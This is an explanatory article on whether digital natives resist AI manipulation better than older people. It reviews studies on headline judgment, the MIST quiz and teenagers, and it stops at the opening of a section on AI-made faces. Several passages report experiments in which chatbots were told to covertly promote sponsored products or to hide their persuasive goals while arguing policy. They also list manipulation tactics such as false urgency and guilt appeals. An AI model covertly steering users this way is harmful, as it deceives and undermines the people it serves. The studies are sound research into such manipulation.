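# Are digital natives better at recognizing manipulation by AI systems?

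## What is a digital native, and what counts as recognizing manipulation?

A digital native is a person who grew up with digital technology rather than first using it as an adult. Studies of how people deal with artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use the term only for people born from about 1997 on. This group covers Generation Z, usually defined as people born from 1997 to 2012, and the children born since, whom many researchers call Generation Alpha. The oldest members of Generation Z turned 29 in 2026.

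Digital natives have a reputation for being hard to fool online. Someone who has dealt with pop-up ads, fake profiles and doctored photos since childhood, the reasoning goes, has had more practice than a grandparent who got a first smartphone at 65. Many people now apply this reasoning to AI systems, especially chatbots (programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language) and computer-generated pictures, videos and voices. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on who counts as a digital native and what a person has to do to recognize manipulation.

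### Where the idea comes from

Marc Prensky, an American writer and designer of educational games, popularized the term "digital native" in *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants* (2001). He argued that students had changed so much that schools no longer suited them. He applied the term to everyone then in kindergarten through college, calling them "native speakers" of the language of computers, video games and the internet. He called older people "digital immigrants", who might learn the language well but would always keep an accent. Examples of the accent included printing out an email to read it and phoning someone to ask whether an email had arrived.

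Prensky estimated that the average college graduate had spent over 10,000 hours playing video games and fewer than 5,000 reading. From this he inferred that digital natives think differently, in that they take in information quickly, do several things at once, prefer pictures to text, jump around in the material and expect frequent rewards. He thought their brains had probably changed physically, but his argument did not depend on this.

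These are predictions about learning and about ease with tools, and Prensky addressed them to teachers. The belief that natives are also hard to manipulate is a later extension, and the language metaphor gives it little support, since people get swindled in their mother tongue all the time. Another of his estimates bears on it more directly: more than 500,000 commercials seen before the end of college. If being sold to teaches people how selling works, that is a lot of lessons. (Their parents had watched plenty of television too.)

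By 2009 Prensky had softened his position and accepted that older people could become digital natives through experience, according to Teaching English with Oxford's *Digital natives fact or fiction* (2011). In 2001 he had defined natives by date of birth. Under the later definition, which is based on use, a programmer of 60 could be more of a native than a teenager who mostly watches videos. A study tests the earlier claim if it sorts people by birth year and the later one if it sorts them by hours of use.

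### What the critics found

The first thorough criticism came from education researchers in Australia. In *The 'digital natives' debate*, Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008) defined the supposed generation as people born between roughly 1980 and 1994, then looked for evidence that they were all highly skilled with technology. They found that access to technology was widespread but skill was uneven. In a survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions, nearly everyone used email and word processors, but only about 21% made their own content for the web, and many were less skilled than the label implies. Among Australian university students, 21% kept a blog. Use also varied with family income, school and home. The researchers concluded that there might be as much variation within the generation as between generations.

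The usage figures reflect the internet of 2006 and are out of date, but a more relevant point in the same review has held up better. Bennett and colleagues doubted that everyday skills carry over to harder ones. A teenager who can find cheats for a computer game, for example, may not be able to judge whether a website is reliable. They cite classroom observations in which students took the first answer a search returned, with little evaluation. The assumption that digital natives are better at recognizing AI manipulation requires that being comfortable with a technology carries over to judging what comes through it.

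Tec de Monterrey's *The digital native is a myth* (2017) summarizes a review from the same year by Paul Kirschner and Pedro De Bruyckere. They concluded that information-savvy digital natives do not exist, and that many young people use technology much as their elders do, to absorb information passively. Despite such evidence, interest in the idea remained strong, as Judd found in *The rise and fall (?) of the digital natives*, which examined search data and education journals from 1998 to 2017.

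The largest body of test data comes from the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS), which tests students in their eighth year of school, most of them 13 or 14 years old. They work through realistic tasks on a computer, such as finding information, judging it and building a presentation from it. *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy* (Fraillon, 2024) reports results for 132,998 students in 34 countries and one further school system, who took the test in 2023. On average, 1% reached the highest of four levels, 27% were at Level 1, the lowest, and still needed direct guidance, and 24% fell below Level 1 and could carry out only the simplest commands under explicit instruction. Students at or below Level 1, about half of the total, did not show that they could make basic judgments about whether digital information was credible, relevant or useful.

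The trend in scores fits Prensky's idea as poorly as their level does. Students in 2023 had grown up with far more technology than those in 2013, yet no country that took part in both years improved, according to *ICILS 2023 international report results and resources now available online*, a summary by the IEA, which runs the test. Average scores fell. Fraillon (2025), in *ICILS*, asked, "Why is student digital literacy decreasing in an increasingly digital world?" He offered no simple answer. School closures during the COVID-19 pandemic may be part of the explanation.

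Nobody over about 15 takes ICILS, so even if eighth-graders do badly on it, older people might do worse. The results do rule out the strong claim that growing up with screens is enough to make a person competent with what appears on them.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers need a definition of manipulation that explains how it differs from other attempts to influence people. A doctor who shows a patient trial results in favor of a vaccine and a caller who tells her that her bank account will close in ten minutes are both trying to influence her. Most people would call only the caller's attempt manipulation.

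*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation for its experiments with chatbots. It uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, and treats manipulation as one form of it. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. This succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately gets around or weakens the other person's ability to reason, by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting the facts.

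Manipulation is distinct from coercion, which takes options away, and from nudging, which changes how options are laid out, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. On the DeepMind account, deception is a special case of manipulation in which the manipulator tries to cause false beliefs, so manipulation does not require a lie. The team tracks eight cues in a chatbot's messages: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A message that makes a user feel cruel for logging off is an appeal to guilt even if every word in it is accurate.

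Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. A manipulative message causes process harm whether or not it works, because it fails to respect the recipient's ability to decide. It causes outcome harm only if the person changes a belief or decision and is worse off as a result.

The definition is clear but hard to apply. "Deliberately" describes a con artist better than a program, so researchers look at the chatbot's instructions and at which manipulative cues appear in its messages. A chatbot can also meet only part of the definition, as when it uses accurate facts to serve a goal that its operator has told it to hide. Its methods are then those of rational persuasion, but it isn't open about its purpose. Most experiments also measure only how far people's opinions moved, which may reflect good arguments, manipulative cues or both. The DeepMind team calls its own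 outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. Someone whose opinion changes a lot may have been too trusting, or may have heard a good argument for the first time.

### Four skills

"Seeing through" an AI system can mean at least four things:

1. telling true statements from false ones;
2. telling AI-made material from human-made material;
3. noticing that someone is trying to influence you;
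4. resisting the influence.

The third has its own literature, which began in consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) use "persuasion knowledge" to mean what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. A shopper who hears "I'd hate for you to miss this" and thinks "he's on commission" is using it. Nelson notes in *JUS Media Programme Building Persuasion Knowledge with Subvertising* that this knowledge grows with mental development and exposure to persuasion tactics. That is a reason to expect older people to recognize manipulation better, contrary to the digital native idea, since a 60-year-old has had forty more years of dealing with salespeople, politicians and persuasive acquaintances than a 20-year-old has. The younger person may know the tactics of the internet better, and we would need evidence to tell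 which kind of experience helps more against a chatbot.

Suppose a woman asks a shopping chatbot for a crime novel. She knows she is talking to a machine, so she has the second skill. The chatbot recommends a book, saying that it is set in Edinburgh and won a prize. She checks both claims and finds that they are true, so she also has the first skill. But she doesn't realize that the chatbot recommended the book because its publisher paid for the recommendation. Once a friend tells her, she is aware of the influence, but she still buys the book because she already wants it.

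In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive from a large catalog. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random and labelled them "sponsored" in their own records. Among people who used an ordinary search page with these books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would give. Among people who talked with a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of this group reported any sense of being steered.

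The researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. Even so, 55.5% chose a promoted book, and the difference from the unwarned group could easily be chance. The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no better on average than the rest. Any one reader might reasonably have preferred a sponsored book, but the books' merits cannot explain why people chose them so much more often. People also seem not to have taken in the warning. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as far among those who had already seen the labels.

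Political conversations show the same gap between the second skill and the fourth, though noticing helped more here. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. With or without a label, 98% to 99% knew they were talking to an AI. Their support for the policy still rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its persuasive goal. They became more aware of the attempt to persuade them, and their opinions moved about half as far, by 6.3 points.

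It is unclear why a disclosure halved the effect in one experiment and hardly changed it in the other. One reason may be that people scroll past the word "Sponsored" every day, whereas a quoted instruction to hide something is unusual and rather alarming. The lower stakes of choosing a free book may also have mattered. Whatever the reason, a person's score on one of the four skills poorly predicts their score on the next, so a study that finds young people good at spotting AI-made pictures does not show that they are hard to manipulate.

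### Why skepticism is not skill

Even a single skill is easy to mismeasure. For example, two people might each judge a set of news headlines, half of them true and half false.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true (hits) | 80% | 60% |
| False headlines called true (false alarms) | 40% | 20% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% |
| Discrimination ability, d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
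| Response bias, c | −0.29 | +0.29 |

Readers A and B are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, but B is less ready to call a headline true. B therefore looks better when only the false headlines are counted, with 80% correct against A's 60%, while A is ahead by the same margin on the true ones.

Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory, a method that they first developed for studying the senses. Discrimination ability is how well a person separates true from false, whatever the person's general tendency to believe. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the usual formula:

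d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. Reader A's score is z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. Reader B's score is z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84), which is also about 1.09. Someone who guesses at random scores 0.

Response bias is the general tendency to answer one way or the other, and its formula takes the average of the same two numbers with the sign reversed:

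c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

A negative c means a person leans toward answering "true", and a positive c means they lean toward "false". The same calculation works for pictures or voices, with "real" and "AI-made" in place of "true" and "false".

B's habit of doubting more can still be sensible. If nine out of ten messages in an inbox are scams, B will judge 78% of them correctly and A only 62%. In a newspaper where nine out of ten stories are true, the figures are reversed. Doubting more helps anyone where most messages are false, but it doesn't require any ability to tell the true ones from the false ones.

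Researchers have often conflated people's ability to tell true news from false with their general tendency to believe or doubt news. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) point out in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* that most misinformation studies report plain accuracy, which can make a training course look more effective than it is. They cite a case in which people caught more false news after an intervention only because they had started calling more news false, including true news. One can also change without the other. In the experiment behind *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people in a hurry judged 69.6% of headlines correctly, against 72.7% for people with time to think, but they were no more inclined to believe or doubt headlines overall.

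Surveys that contain only false statements are especially hard to interpret. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, found that 60% of Americans aged 13 to 17 agreed with at least four of the conspiracy theories on its list, compared with 49% of adults (Prothero, 2023, *Teens Are ‘Digital Natives,’ But More Susceptible to Online Conspiracies Than Adults*). Teenagers may be worse at recognizing a conspiracy theory, or they may just agree more readily with any survey statement. We can't tell which without some true statements on the list.

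General distrust can even accompany poor judgment. Puebla and colleagues asked 634 people in Chile, nearly all university students, with an average age of 22, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. They also measured "naïve skepticism", a habit of rejecting what scientists, governments and the press say without weighing the evidence. The more naïvely skeptical participants believed more of the false headlines and were worse at separating true from false. A young person who says "I don't trust anything online" is therefore describing, at best, their response bias.

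### Age, birth year and the date of the survey

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 20-year-olds trust chatbots more than 60-year-olds do. This could be an age effect, in which young people are more trusting and grow warier as they get older. It could also be a cohort effect, which comes from when people were born and grew up. In that case, people born in 2006 trust machines because they grew up with them, and they will still trust them in 2066. The digital native idea is a claim about cohorts, but the survey results would be consistent with either explanation.

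The trouble is arithmetical, and a larger sample does not help. Give or take a birthday,

year of survey = year of birth + age

Everyone in a single survey answers in the same year, so someone who is a year older was also born a year earlier. Suppose trust changes by *a* points for each year of age and by *b* points for each later year of birth. The survey can then measure only *a* − *b*, the difference in trust per year of age. If trust falls by half a point per year of age, the cause could be entirely age (*a* = −0.5, *b* = 0), entirely cohort (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.5), or any other combination where *a* − *b* = −0.5, including two large effects that nearly cancel.

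Repeating the survey helps, but it introduces a third influence, the period, meaning things that happen to everyone at a certain time, such as a scandal about a chatbot or a sudden improvement in fake video. A researcher who compares the 20-year-olds of 2016 with those of 2026 holds age fixed but can't separate the effects of cohort and period, while one who follows people born in 1996 for ten years holds cohort fixed but can't separate the effects of age and period. Because any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third, more data can't separate the three trends without an outside assumption, such as that a particular event affected everybody equally.

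The ICILS decline is a case of the first kind. The test always goes to the same school grade, so age cannot explain the fall in scores since 2013. The fall may come from how the later students grew up or from something about the years in which they sat the test, and the pandemic could count as either. Because AI systems are so new, research on AI and manipulation consists largely of one-off surveys and experiments, which cannot rule out age as the cause of a difference between young and old.

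"Young" is also a loose term. In 2026 it covers people aged 5, 15 and 25, who are all digital natives by birth year. The 5-year-old may not yet understand that an advertisement is meant to sell something. Memory and the ability to handle several pieces of information at once keep developing through childhood and adolescence, which is one reason Bennett and colleagues objected to generalizing about "young people". Results for one of these ages are weak evidence about the other two, and online persuasion experiments usually recruit only adults.

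The three also differ in what they grew up with. ChatGPT, the first chatbot of its kind to reach a mass audience, came out in November 2022, when the 25-year-old was about 21, the teenager about 11 and the child about 1. The 25-year-old grew up with search engines and social media but first encountered conversational AI as an adult, in the same year as people two generations older.

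## Do younger people tell true news from false better than older people?

Psychologists usually study this question by showing people a series of headlines, often laid out like social media posts, and asking which are true. They take most of the false headlines from fact-checking organizations such as Snopes, and most of the true ones from mainstream news outlets. Researchers often ask participants their age too, though for a long time few made much use of this information.

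### Thirty-one American experiments

Sultan and colleagues analyzed the raw data from 31 of these experiments, all of them American, covering 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people aged 18 to 88. Most meta-analyses average published results, but this one used each person's answer to each headline. The team could therefore estimate how well people told true headlines from false ones separately from their general tendency to call headlines true or false, while controlling for education, gender, politics and analytical thinking.

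Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. On average, people judged 67.9% of the headlines correctly and did not lean toward either answer. Discrimination ability averaged 1.19 and rose by 0.38 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.47) for roughly every 31 years of age, which is two standard deviations, the unit the paper uses. Older people also leaned more toward answering "false", with response bias shifting 0.19 in that direction over the same age span (interval 0.14 to 0.24).

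For an average participant and an average headline, these numbers imply that a 26-year-old judges about 71% of true headlines and 67% of false ones correctly, while a 57-year-old judges about 71% of true headlines and 79% of false ones correctly. The older reader is more inclined to judge any headline false, which alone would mean getting fewer true headlines right, but being better at telling true from false makes up for this. On a list of 20 headlines, half of them true, the 57-year-old would get about one more right.

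To display the results, the researchers also sorted participants into three age groups: 18 to 31, 32 to 47 and 48 to 88. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?* gives these ranges and reports a comment by Ralf Kurvers, a co-author, that the youngest group did worse despite its reputation as digital natives. The label fits that group loosely, because the experiments ran from 2006 to 2023 and its members could have been born any time from 1975 to 2005. Many were millennials, who count as digital natives under Prensky's original definition but not under the one that starts around 1997.

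A 31-year difference in age mattered about as much as political party, with Republicans' discrimination ability 0.42 lower than Democrats'. Analytical thinking, measured with puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, mattered more. A two-standard-deviation difference in puzzle scores corresponded to a 0.66 difference in discrimination ability. Formal education made hardly any difference (0.07).

Scores differed greatly by recruitment method, which casts some doubt on the age result. People recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, scored 0.60 higher than people recruited through Lucid, a survey recruitment service. Sultan and colleagues caution that older people who join online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. If they also outperform their peers by as much as Mechanical Turk users outperformed Lucid users, older people's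 advantage could vanish in the general population. Young participants are volunteers too, but taking online surveys is less unusual for young people than for older people.

A more representative sample supports part of this worry. *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) used three surveys from 2018 with 9,944 respondents, whom the polling company YouGov had selected to resemble the American public. Older people rated false headlines as less accurate than younger people did, but there was no detectable difference between the age groups in overall ability to tell true from false. Older people's advantage therefore shrank in this sample but did not reverse. Even these respondents had signed up for online surveys, so the results are weak evidence about 80-year-olds who never go online.

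Nobody has established why older participants sometimes do better. They may know more because they have followed the news for longer, or they may pay more attention to where a story comes from. A fair criticism of headline tests is that they reward knowledge of politics and current affairs. Someone who remembers how a party voted on a bill can reject a false headline about the vote without any special skill.

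Ben Lyons, who led the 2018 analysis, found that digital literacy, or understanding of online environments, falls with age in his samples, while news literacy, or understanding of how journalists produce news, rises with it, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026). A headline test draws mainly on news literacy, whereas a test of knowledge about how feeds and websites work might well favor younger people.

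Lyons also found that younger adults who stop and reflect reject much more false news than those who go with their first impression. Reflection makes less difference among older adults, who he thinks rely more on what they already know. If he is right, an older reader's advantage should shrink on subjects that are new to everyone.

Still, knowledge is a legitimate way to tell true from false, and outside the laboratory people often have no time for any other. The results show that young adults are no better, and probably somewhat worse, at judging news, but given the complaint, they do not show that young adults reason less well.

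### A quiz that 66,000 people took

Experiments that use different headlines are hard to compare, so psychologists at the University of Cambridge built a standard test, which they describe in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. Test-takers sort 20 headlines, 10 real and 10 fake, without looking anything up. The score is the number they sort correctly, and guessing gives about 10.

The researchers generated the fake headlines with what the University of Cambridge calls an early version of ChatGPT. They took the real ones from sources with a record of accuracy and little political slant, then narrowed more than 400 real and fake candidates down to 20. Of the ten real headlines they kept, eight came from the pollsters Pew and Gallup and two came from news agencies.

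MIST therefore partly answers another objection, that humans wrote nearly all the falsehoods in this research, so we can learn nothing about AI from them. Young people also do worse on machine-written headlines (see the scores below). But this evidence is limited, because the fake headlines are single sentences from a weak model, and people picked the best of them by hand. A chatbot in 2026 can write a whole article, answer objections to it and adjust its tone to the reader.

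Yara Kyrychenko, Hyunjin Koo and colleagues put the test on a public website, and between June 2023 and July 2024 more than 114,000 people submitted answers for research. Dolan (2025), in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*, describes their analysis of 66,242 of these people, from the 24 countries with at least 250 participants each. The average scores by generation appear in ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?*:

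| Generation | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Generation Z | 16.42 |
| Millennials | 17.58 |
| Generation X | 17.86 |
| Baby boomers | 17.84 |

Generation Z scored 1.2 to 1.4 headlines lower than the other three generations, which were within 0.3 of one another. That gap is close to the difference that the 31 American experiments imply for people three decades apart in age. Millennials, many of whom also grew up with the internet, did nearly as well as their parents' generation.

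Education could explain some of this, since many Generation Z participants were too young to have finished a degree. People with a high school education or less averaged 16.35, while people with a graduate or professional degree averaged 17.92, a slightly larger gap than the one between generations. The researchers examined education, gender and politics along with generation, and still found Generation Z more vulnerable.

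Participants were an unusual group who had chosen to take the quiz, many after seeing it in the news or on social media. Of those who gave their politics, 52,082 picked one of the three liberal options and 4,491 picked one of the three conservative ones. Americans on the website averaged 17.64, while a YouGov poll sample weighted to match American adults averaged 13, a difference more than three times the largest gap between generations. When scores are this high, groups have little room to differ, so the website's results may understate how far young people in general lag behind.

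Generation Z did better than other generations on one measure, the accuracy of their self-assessment. Participants used a five-point scale to rate their own ability to tell real news from fake. Generation Z was less confident than other generations, and their ratings tracked their actual scores more closely.

Generation Z participants were usually right about how good they were at telling true news from false. Confidence was a weaker guide to ability among older participants, perhaps partly because their scores bunched near the top and so varied little. Even so, people who know they are bad at spotting false news can decide to check a story before believing it, which the quiz doesn't measure.

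### A poll of the American public

YouGov gave the test, with slight changes to three headlines, to 1,516 adult citizens in April 2023 and weighted the answers to match the population. Adults under 45 averaged 12 out of 20, and those 45 and over averaged 15. Scientific American's *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?* reports that 36% of people aged 18 to 29 got 10 or fewer right, no better than chance, compared with 9% of people aged 65 and over.

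Low scores in the poll do not seem to be peculiar to Generation Z, the people born after 1996. Across all adults under 45, 37% got 10 or fewer right, almost the same share as among the under-30s, so people aged 30 to 44 must have done about as badly. Millennials did well on the website, but perhaps it attracted an especially well-informed set of them.

Younger adults were worse than older adults at recognizing both real and fake headlines. They recognized about 6 of the 10 real headlines and 6 of the 10 fake ones, while older adults recognized 8 and 7. Only 55% of adults under 45 accepted "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms" as real, compared with 72% of older adults. But 42% of the younger group believed a fake headline about oil companies and the military-industrial complex controlling the media, compared with 20% of older adults. General distrust would explain why younger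 adults more often doubted the Hyatt headline, but not why they more often believed the one about the media.

Taken at face value, the rounded averages give a discrimination ability of about 0.5 for people under 45 and 1.4 for people 45 and over. In these averages, older adults leaned slightly toward answering "real", whereas in the 31 experiments they leaned toward "false". Older people discriminated better in both sets of results, but how much they doubt seems to depend on the headlines.

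Some of the fake headlines are open to criticism. One claims that government officials have manipulated stock prices to hide scandals, and 51% of under-45s called it real, compared with 41% of older adults. It names no country, official or date, so people who called it real may just have been expressing a low opinion of governments.

YouGov also found that 30% of people who spent two hours a day or less online for recreation were in the top group, with 17 or more correct answers, compared with 15% of those who spent nine hours or more. We would expect the opposite if exposure to the internet taught people to tell true news from false.

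YouGov's finding does not show that time online makes people worse at telling true news from false. Heavy users are younger on average, and they may differ in education or in where they get their news. YouGov did not report whether the link held among people of the same age. *Problematic social media use* reports a related experiment with news articles presented as social media posts. The more problematic a person's use of social media was, the more credible they found the false articles, though they did not find articles in general more credible. Such users seem to be worse at telling true from false rather than readier to believe everything, but this is still a correlation.

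### Does the subject make a difference?

Magda Osman, a Cambridge researcher who did not work on MIST, told Scientific American that the team had done a good job but that some headlines were less clear-cut than the labels "real" and "fake" suggest. One says that Democrats support federal spending on science more than Republicans do, and Osman pointed out that a reader can't tell whether this means voters or members of Congress. The difference matters, Osman said, because Republican politicians have sometimes spent more on certain kinds of research through the defense budget. Rakoen Maertens, who led the development of the test, accepted that small differences between individuals mean little, so someone who gets 18 right may be as resilient as someone who gets 20.

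That reply deals with individual scores. Ambiguous headlines add noise to everyone's score, but averaging over thousands of people removes most of it. Such headlines would bias the comparison only if younger people tended to read them differently from older people.

Osman's other criticism, that a single score hides differences between topics, is harder to answer. She suggested that false claims about sexual health or COVID-19 might fool young people more easily than their parents, and false claims about climate change less easily. Sultan and colleagues did compare topics, and found that people judged political and health headlines about as well as headlines on other topics. But they left age out of that comparison, so it doesn't show whether older people's advantage is the same for every topic.

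The evidence on COVID-19 mostly fits her guess. The 2020 study *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* found that older people were less susceptible in Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The relationship was more than twice as strong in Ireland as in the United States. In Mexico, older people were more susceptible.

Older Americans may have more trouble than younger ones judging other health claims. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* summarizes research by Lyons and colleagues on more than 1,000 people, in which older adults had greater difficulty telling whether a health headline was true and also came across more dubious material. Henry reports in *Older people are more likely to be exposed to online health misinformation* that exposure to low-credibility health content was limited overall but concentrated among people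 over 60. Older adults watched less YouTube than the young, but a larger share of what they watched came from poor sources.

Health claims are the clearest exception to the pattern in the headline experiments, which makes some sense. A 70-year-old with arthritis has more reason than a 20-year-old to look for remedies and to hope that one works. Long experience of politics also doesn't help much in judging claims about remedies such as turmeric.

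The evidence is even less settled outside rich English-speaking countries. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, found no demographic profile that consistently predicted susceptibility. Demographic patterns varied with the claim and the setting.

### Teenagers

The headline experiments recruited only adults, so they leave out the youngest digital natives. Ma, Sultan and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in misinformation research as a whole in *Understanding the impact of misinformation on adolescents*. They argue that results for adults may not apply to adolescents, because adolescents encounter different kinds of false information and are changing quickly socially, emotionally and intellectually.

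The few direct comparisons with adults are weak. The best-known, a 2023 survey on conspiracy theories by the advocacy group Center for Countering Digital Hate, included false statements but no true ones.

Stanford University researchers showed more than 3,000 high school students across the United States a video from social media that claimed to show voter fraud. The students could search the web in a new browser tab, and a quick search would have shown that the video was false. One of the researchers told Children and Screens, an organization concerned with young people's use of media, that three of the students traced the video to its Russian source.

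The three in 3,000 were the students who found out where the video came from. More of them may have doubted it without tracing its source. The Stanford team also did not give the same task to the students' parents, who might not have opened a new tab to check the video either.

*Trust issues* (Brown and Gummerum, 2025) reviews a study in which 83 of 125 students failed to recognize a satirical news article as satire. Some found it credible, and others rejected it for irrelevant reasons, such as its appearance or the ending of its web address. In another study, 12- and 13-year-olds judged websites by signs such as a copyright symbol. About a fifth of them knew better criteria, such as the author's expertise, but most had trouble applying them.

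Brown and Gummerum then ran their own experiment with 375 adolescents in England, 153 aged 11 to 16 and 222 aged 16 to 20. Each participant read two pairs of webpages, one about octopus intelligence and the other about antibiotic resistance. One page in each pair was accurate. The other contained four mistakes, which were spelling errors in one pair and factual errors in the other. The two pages gave conflicting answers to four questions, and participants scored a point for each answer they took from the accurate page. Picking a page at random would give an average of 2 points per pair.

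The older adolescents averaged 2.36 when the bad page had factual errors, or 2.58 if they had first practiced on true and false headlines. Both scores are slightly better than chance. No other score, including any from the younger group, differed reliably from chance. The practice made no reliable difference to which pages people trusted.

When the researchers asked participants to click on the errors, the younger group found about one factual error in four, and 60% of those who had not practiced found none. The younger group was better at spotting spelling mistakes and found about two of the four. That was slightly more than the older group found, although the younger group had somewhat simpler pages. More than 60% of all participants did not mention accuracy when they explained their choices. They talked about layout, color, pictures and ease of reading, or said that a page looked "scientific"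 or "professional".

Appearance has always been a poor guide to accuracy, and it is getting worse because anyone can now ask an AI system for a clean page without spelling mistakes. A 13-year-old who relies on typos to spot false news will find nothing wrong with such a page.

All 375 participants grew up with the internet, so being a digital native can't explain why the older ones did better. Greater maturity or more schooling probably does. The older group included undergraduates at the University of Warwick, a selective university, so some of the difference may reflect who took part rather than age. But if the skill improves during the teens, it may keep improving in adulthood. The low scores of Generation Z adults may then partly reflect their age, and to that extent would rise as they get older.

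Two smaller results also suggest that many teenagers have trouble telling true from false. In 2022 only 11% of British 11- to 17-year-olds could consistently identify genuine posts, according to research by the communications regulator Ofcom cited in Digital Watch's *Teens struggle to spot misinformation despite daily social media use*. Becker's Hospital Review reports an experiment with 300 people aged 16 to 19 in which 48% trusted real health messages more than fake ones, just over 40% trusted both about equally, and 11% trusted the fake ones more. Like the ICILS scores, these results include no figure for adults.

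### Why older Americans share more false news

Older Americans do share more false news than younger ones. In 2019, Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker published an analysis of Facebook posts from the 2016 presidential campaign. Users over 65 had shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as users aged 18 to 29, even after controlling for ideology and education, according to *A systematic review on fake news research*. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found a similar age pattern on Twitter.

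Most people of any age shared no fake news. *Who shares fake news on social media?* reports that only about 8.5% of the American respondents in the Facebook study had posted even one such article. One age group can therefore share many times as much fake news as another even when almost nobody in either group shares any. Almost all 18- to 29-year-olds in 2016 were millennials, so these figures provide very little evidence about Generation Z.

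Older people are decent judges of headlines, yet they are also the main sharers of false ones. The good judges and the sharers may be different people, since the headline experiments and the studies of online behavior used different samples. Lyons and colleagues checked this by combining survey answers with web browsing records from some of the same respondents. Even in this combined data, older Americans visited more dubious news sites but were no worse at telling true headlines from false.

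In one of the surveys, Lyons and colleagues gave a random half of the respondents ten brief tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's judgments, but they did not help older respondents any more than younger ones. The usual explanation is that older people lack digital skills, in which case the tips should have helped them most. The evidence against this explanation is indirect, because the surveys did not measure digital literacy, and a short list of tips may not teach the skills that older people lack.

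Lyons and colleagues put more weight on partisanship. Older respondents were more loyal to their party, disliked the other side more, and were more inclined to believe stories that suited their own side. Older people rated hyperpartisan news, which is heavily slanted but not demonstrably false, as more accurate than younger people did.

Headline experiments and records of browsing and sharing may give different results for older people largely because they measure different things. The experiments mostly test claims that fact-checkers have declared false. The records usually count everything from a list of disreputable sites, which publish slanted stories as well as invented ones, as Dolan (2024) explains. An older reader can reject an invented story about a politician's secret illness and still share a very unfair account of the same politician's tax plan. Because a skilled manipulator does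 not need to say anything false, slanted stories may be more important than invented ones for understanding manipulation.

More recent work supports this account. A University of Colorado Boulder study of nearly 2,500 adults in the United States and Brazil found that people aged 55 and over were more likely to share political misinformation. The researchers attributed this to partisanship rather than to an inability to tell fake from real, according to MedBound Times' *Older Adults Share More Political Misinformation. Here's Why*.

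People also tend to believe a claim more once they have seen it before, and *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (Lyons, 2023) found that this effect is stronger in older Americans. Someone who follows political news closely will see the same false story many times. However, Lyons judged the effect too small to explain most of the sharing of false news, and thought that hostility to the other party might matter more.

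The pattern may also be partly specific to the United States. In surveys in Germany and the United Kingdom, younger respondents shared fake news more often than older ones, and most of the sharing was accidental, according to *Ability of detecting and willingness to share fake news*. People who share a false story by accident didn't notice that it was false, a mistake young adults make more often in the headline tests. Those who share a story because it hurts the other party may not have considered whether it was true.

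## Are younger people better at spotting AI-made images, voices and scam messages?

Headline tests favor people who have followed the news for decades. Telling a photograph of a face from an AI-made one depends instead on eyesight, attention to small details and knowing what image generators tend to get wrong. Following the news doesn't help much with any of these, but spending time where AI-made pictures circulate might. If growing up online helps people recognize manipulation at all, it should help them recognize AI-made faces.

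Adults in their twenties and thirties are clearly better than people over 50 at spotting AI-made faces. Their advantage is less certain for voices, and there is little sign of one for video or written text. For scams, the answer depends on whether researchers measure people's judgments of messages, their clicks or the money they lose.

### Faces

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 on an open website between August 2025 and January 2026. To make the AI portraits, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each describe the same 70 photographs of real people and then generate a new portrait from each description. After four practice pictures with feedback, participants saw 20 portraits one at a time, ten of them real, and answered "real" or "AI" with no time limit.

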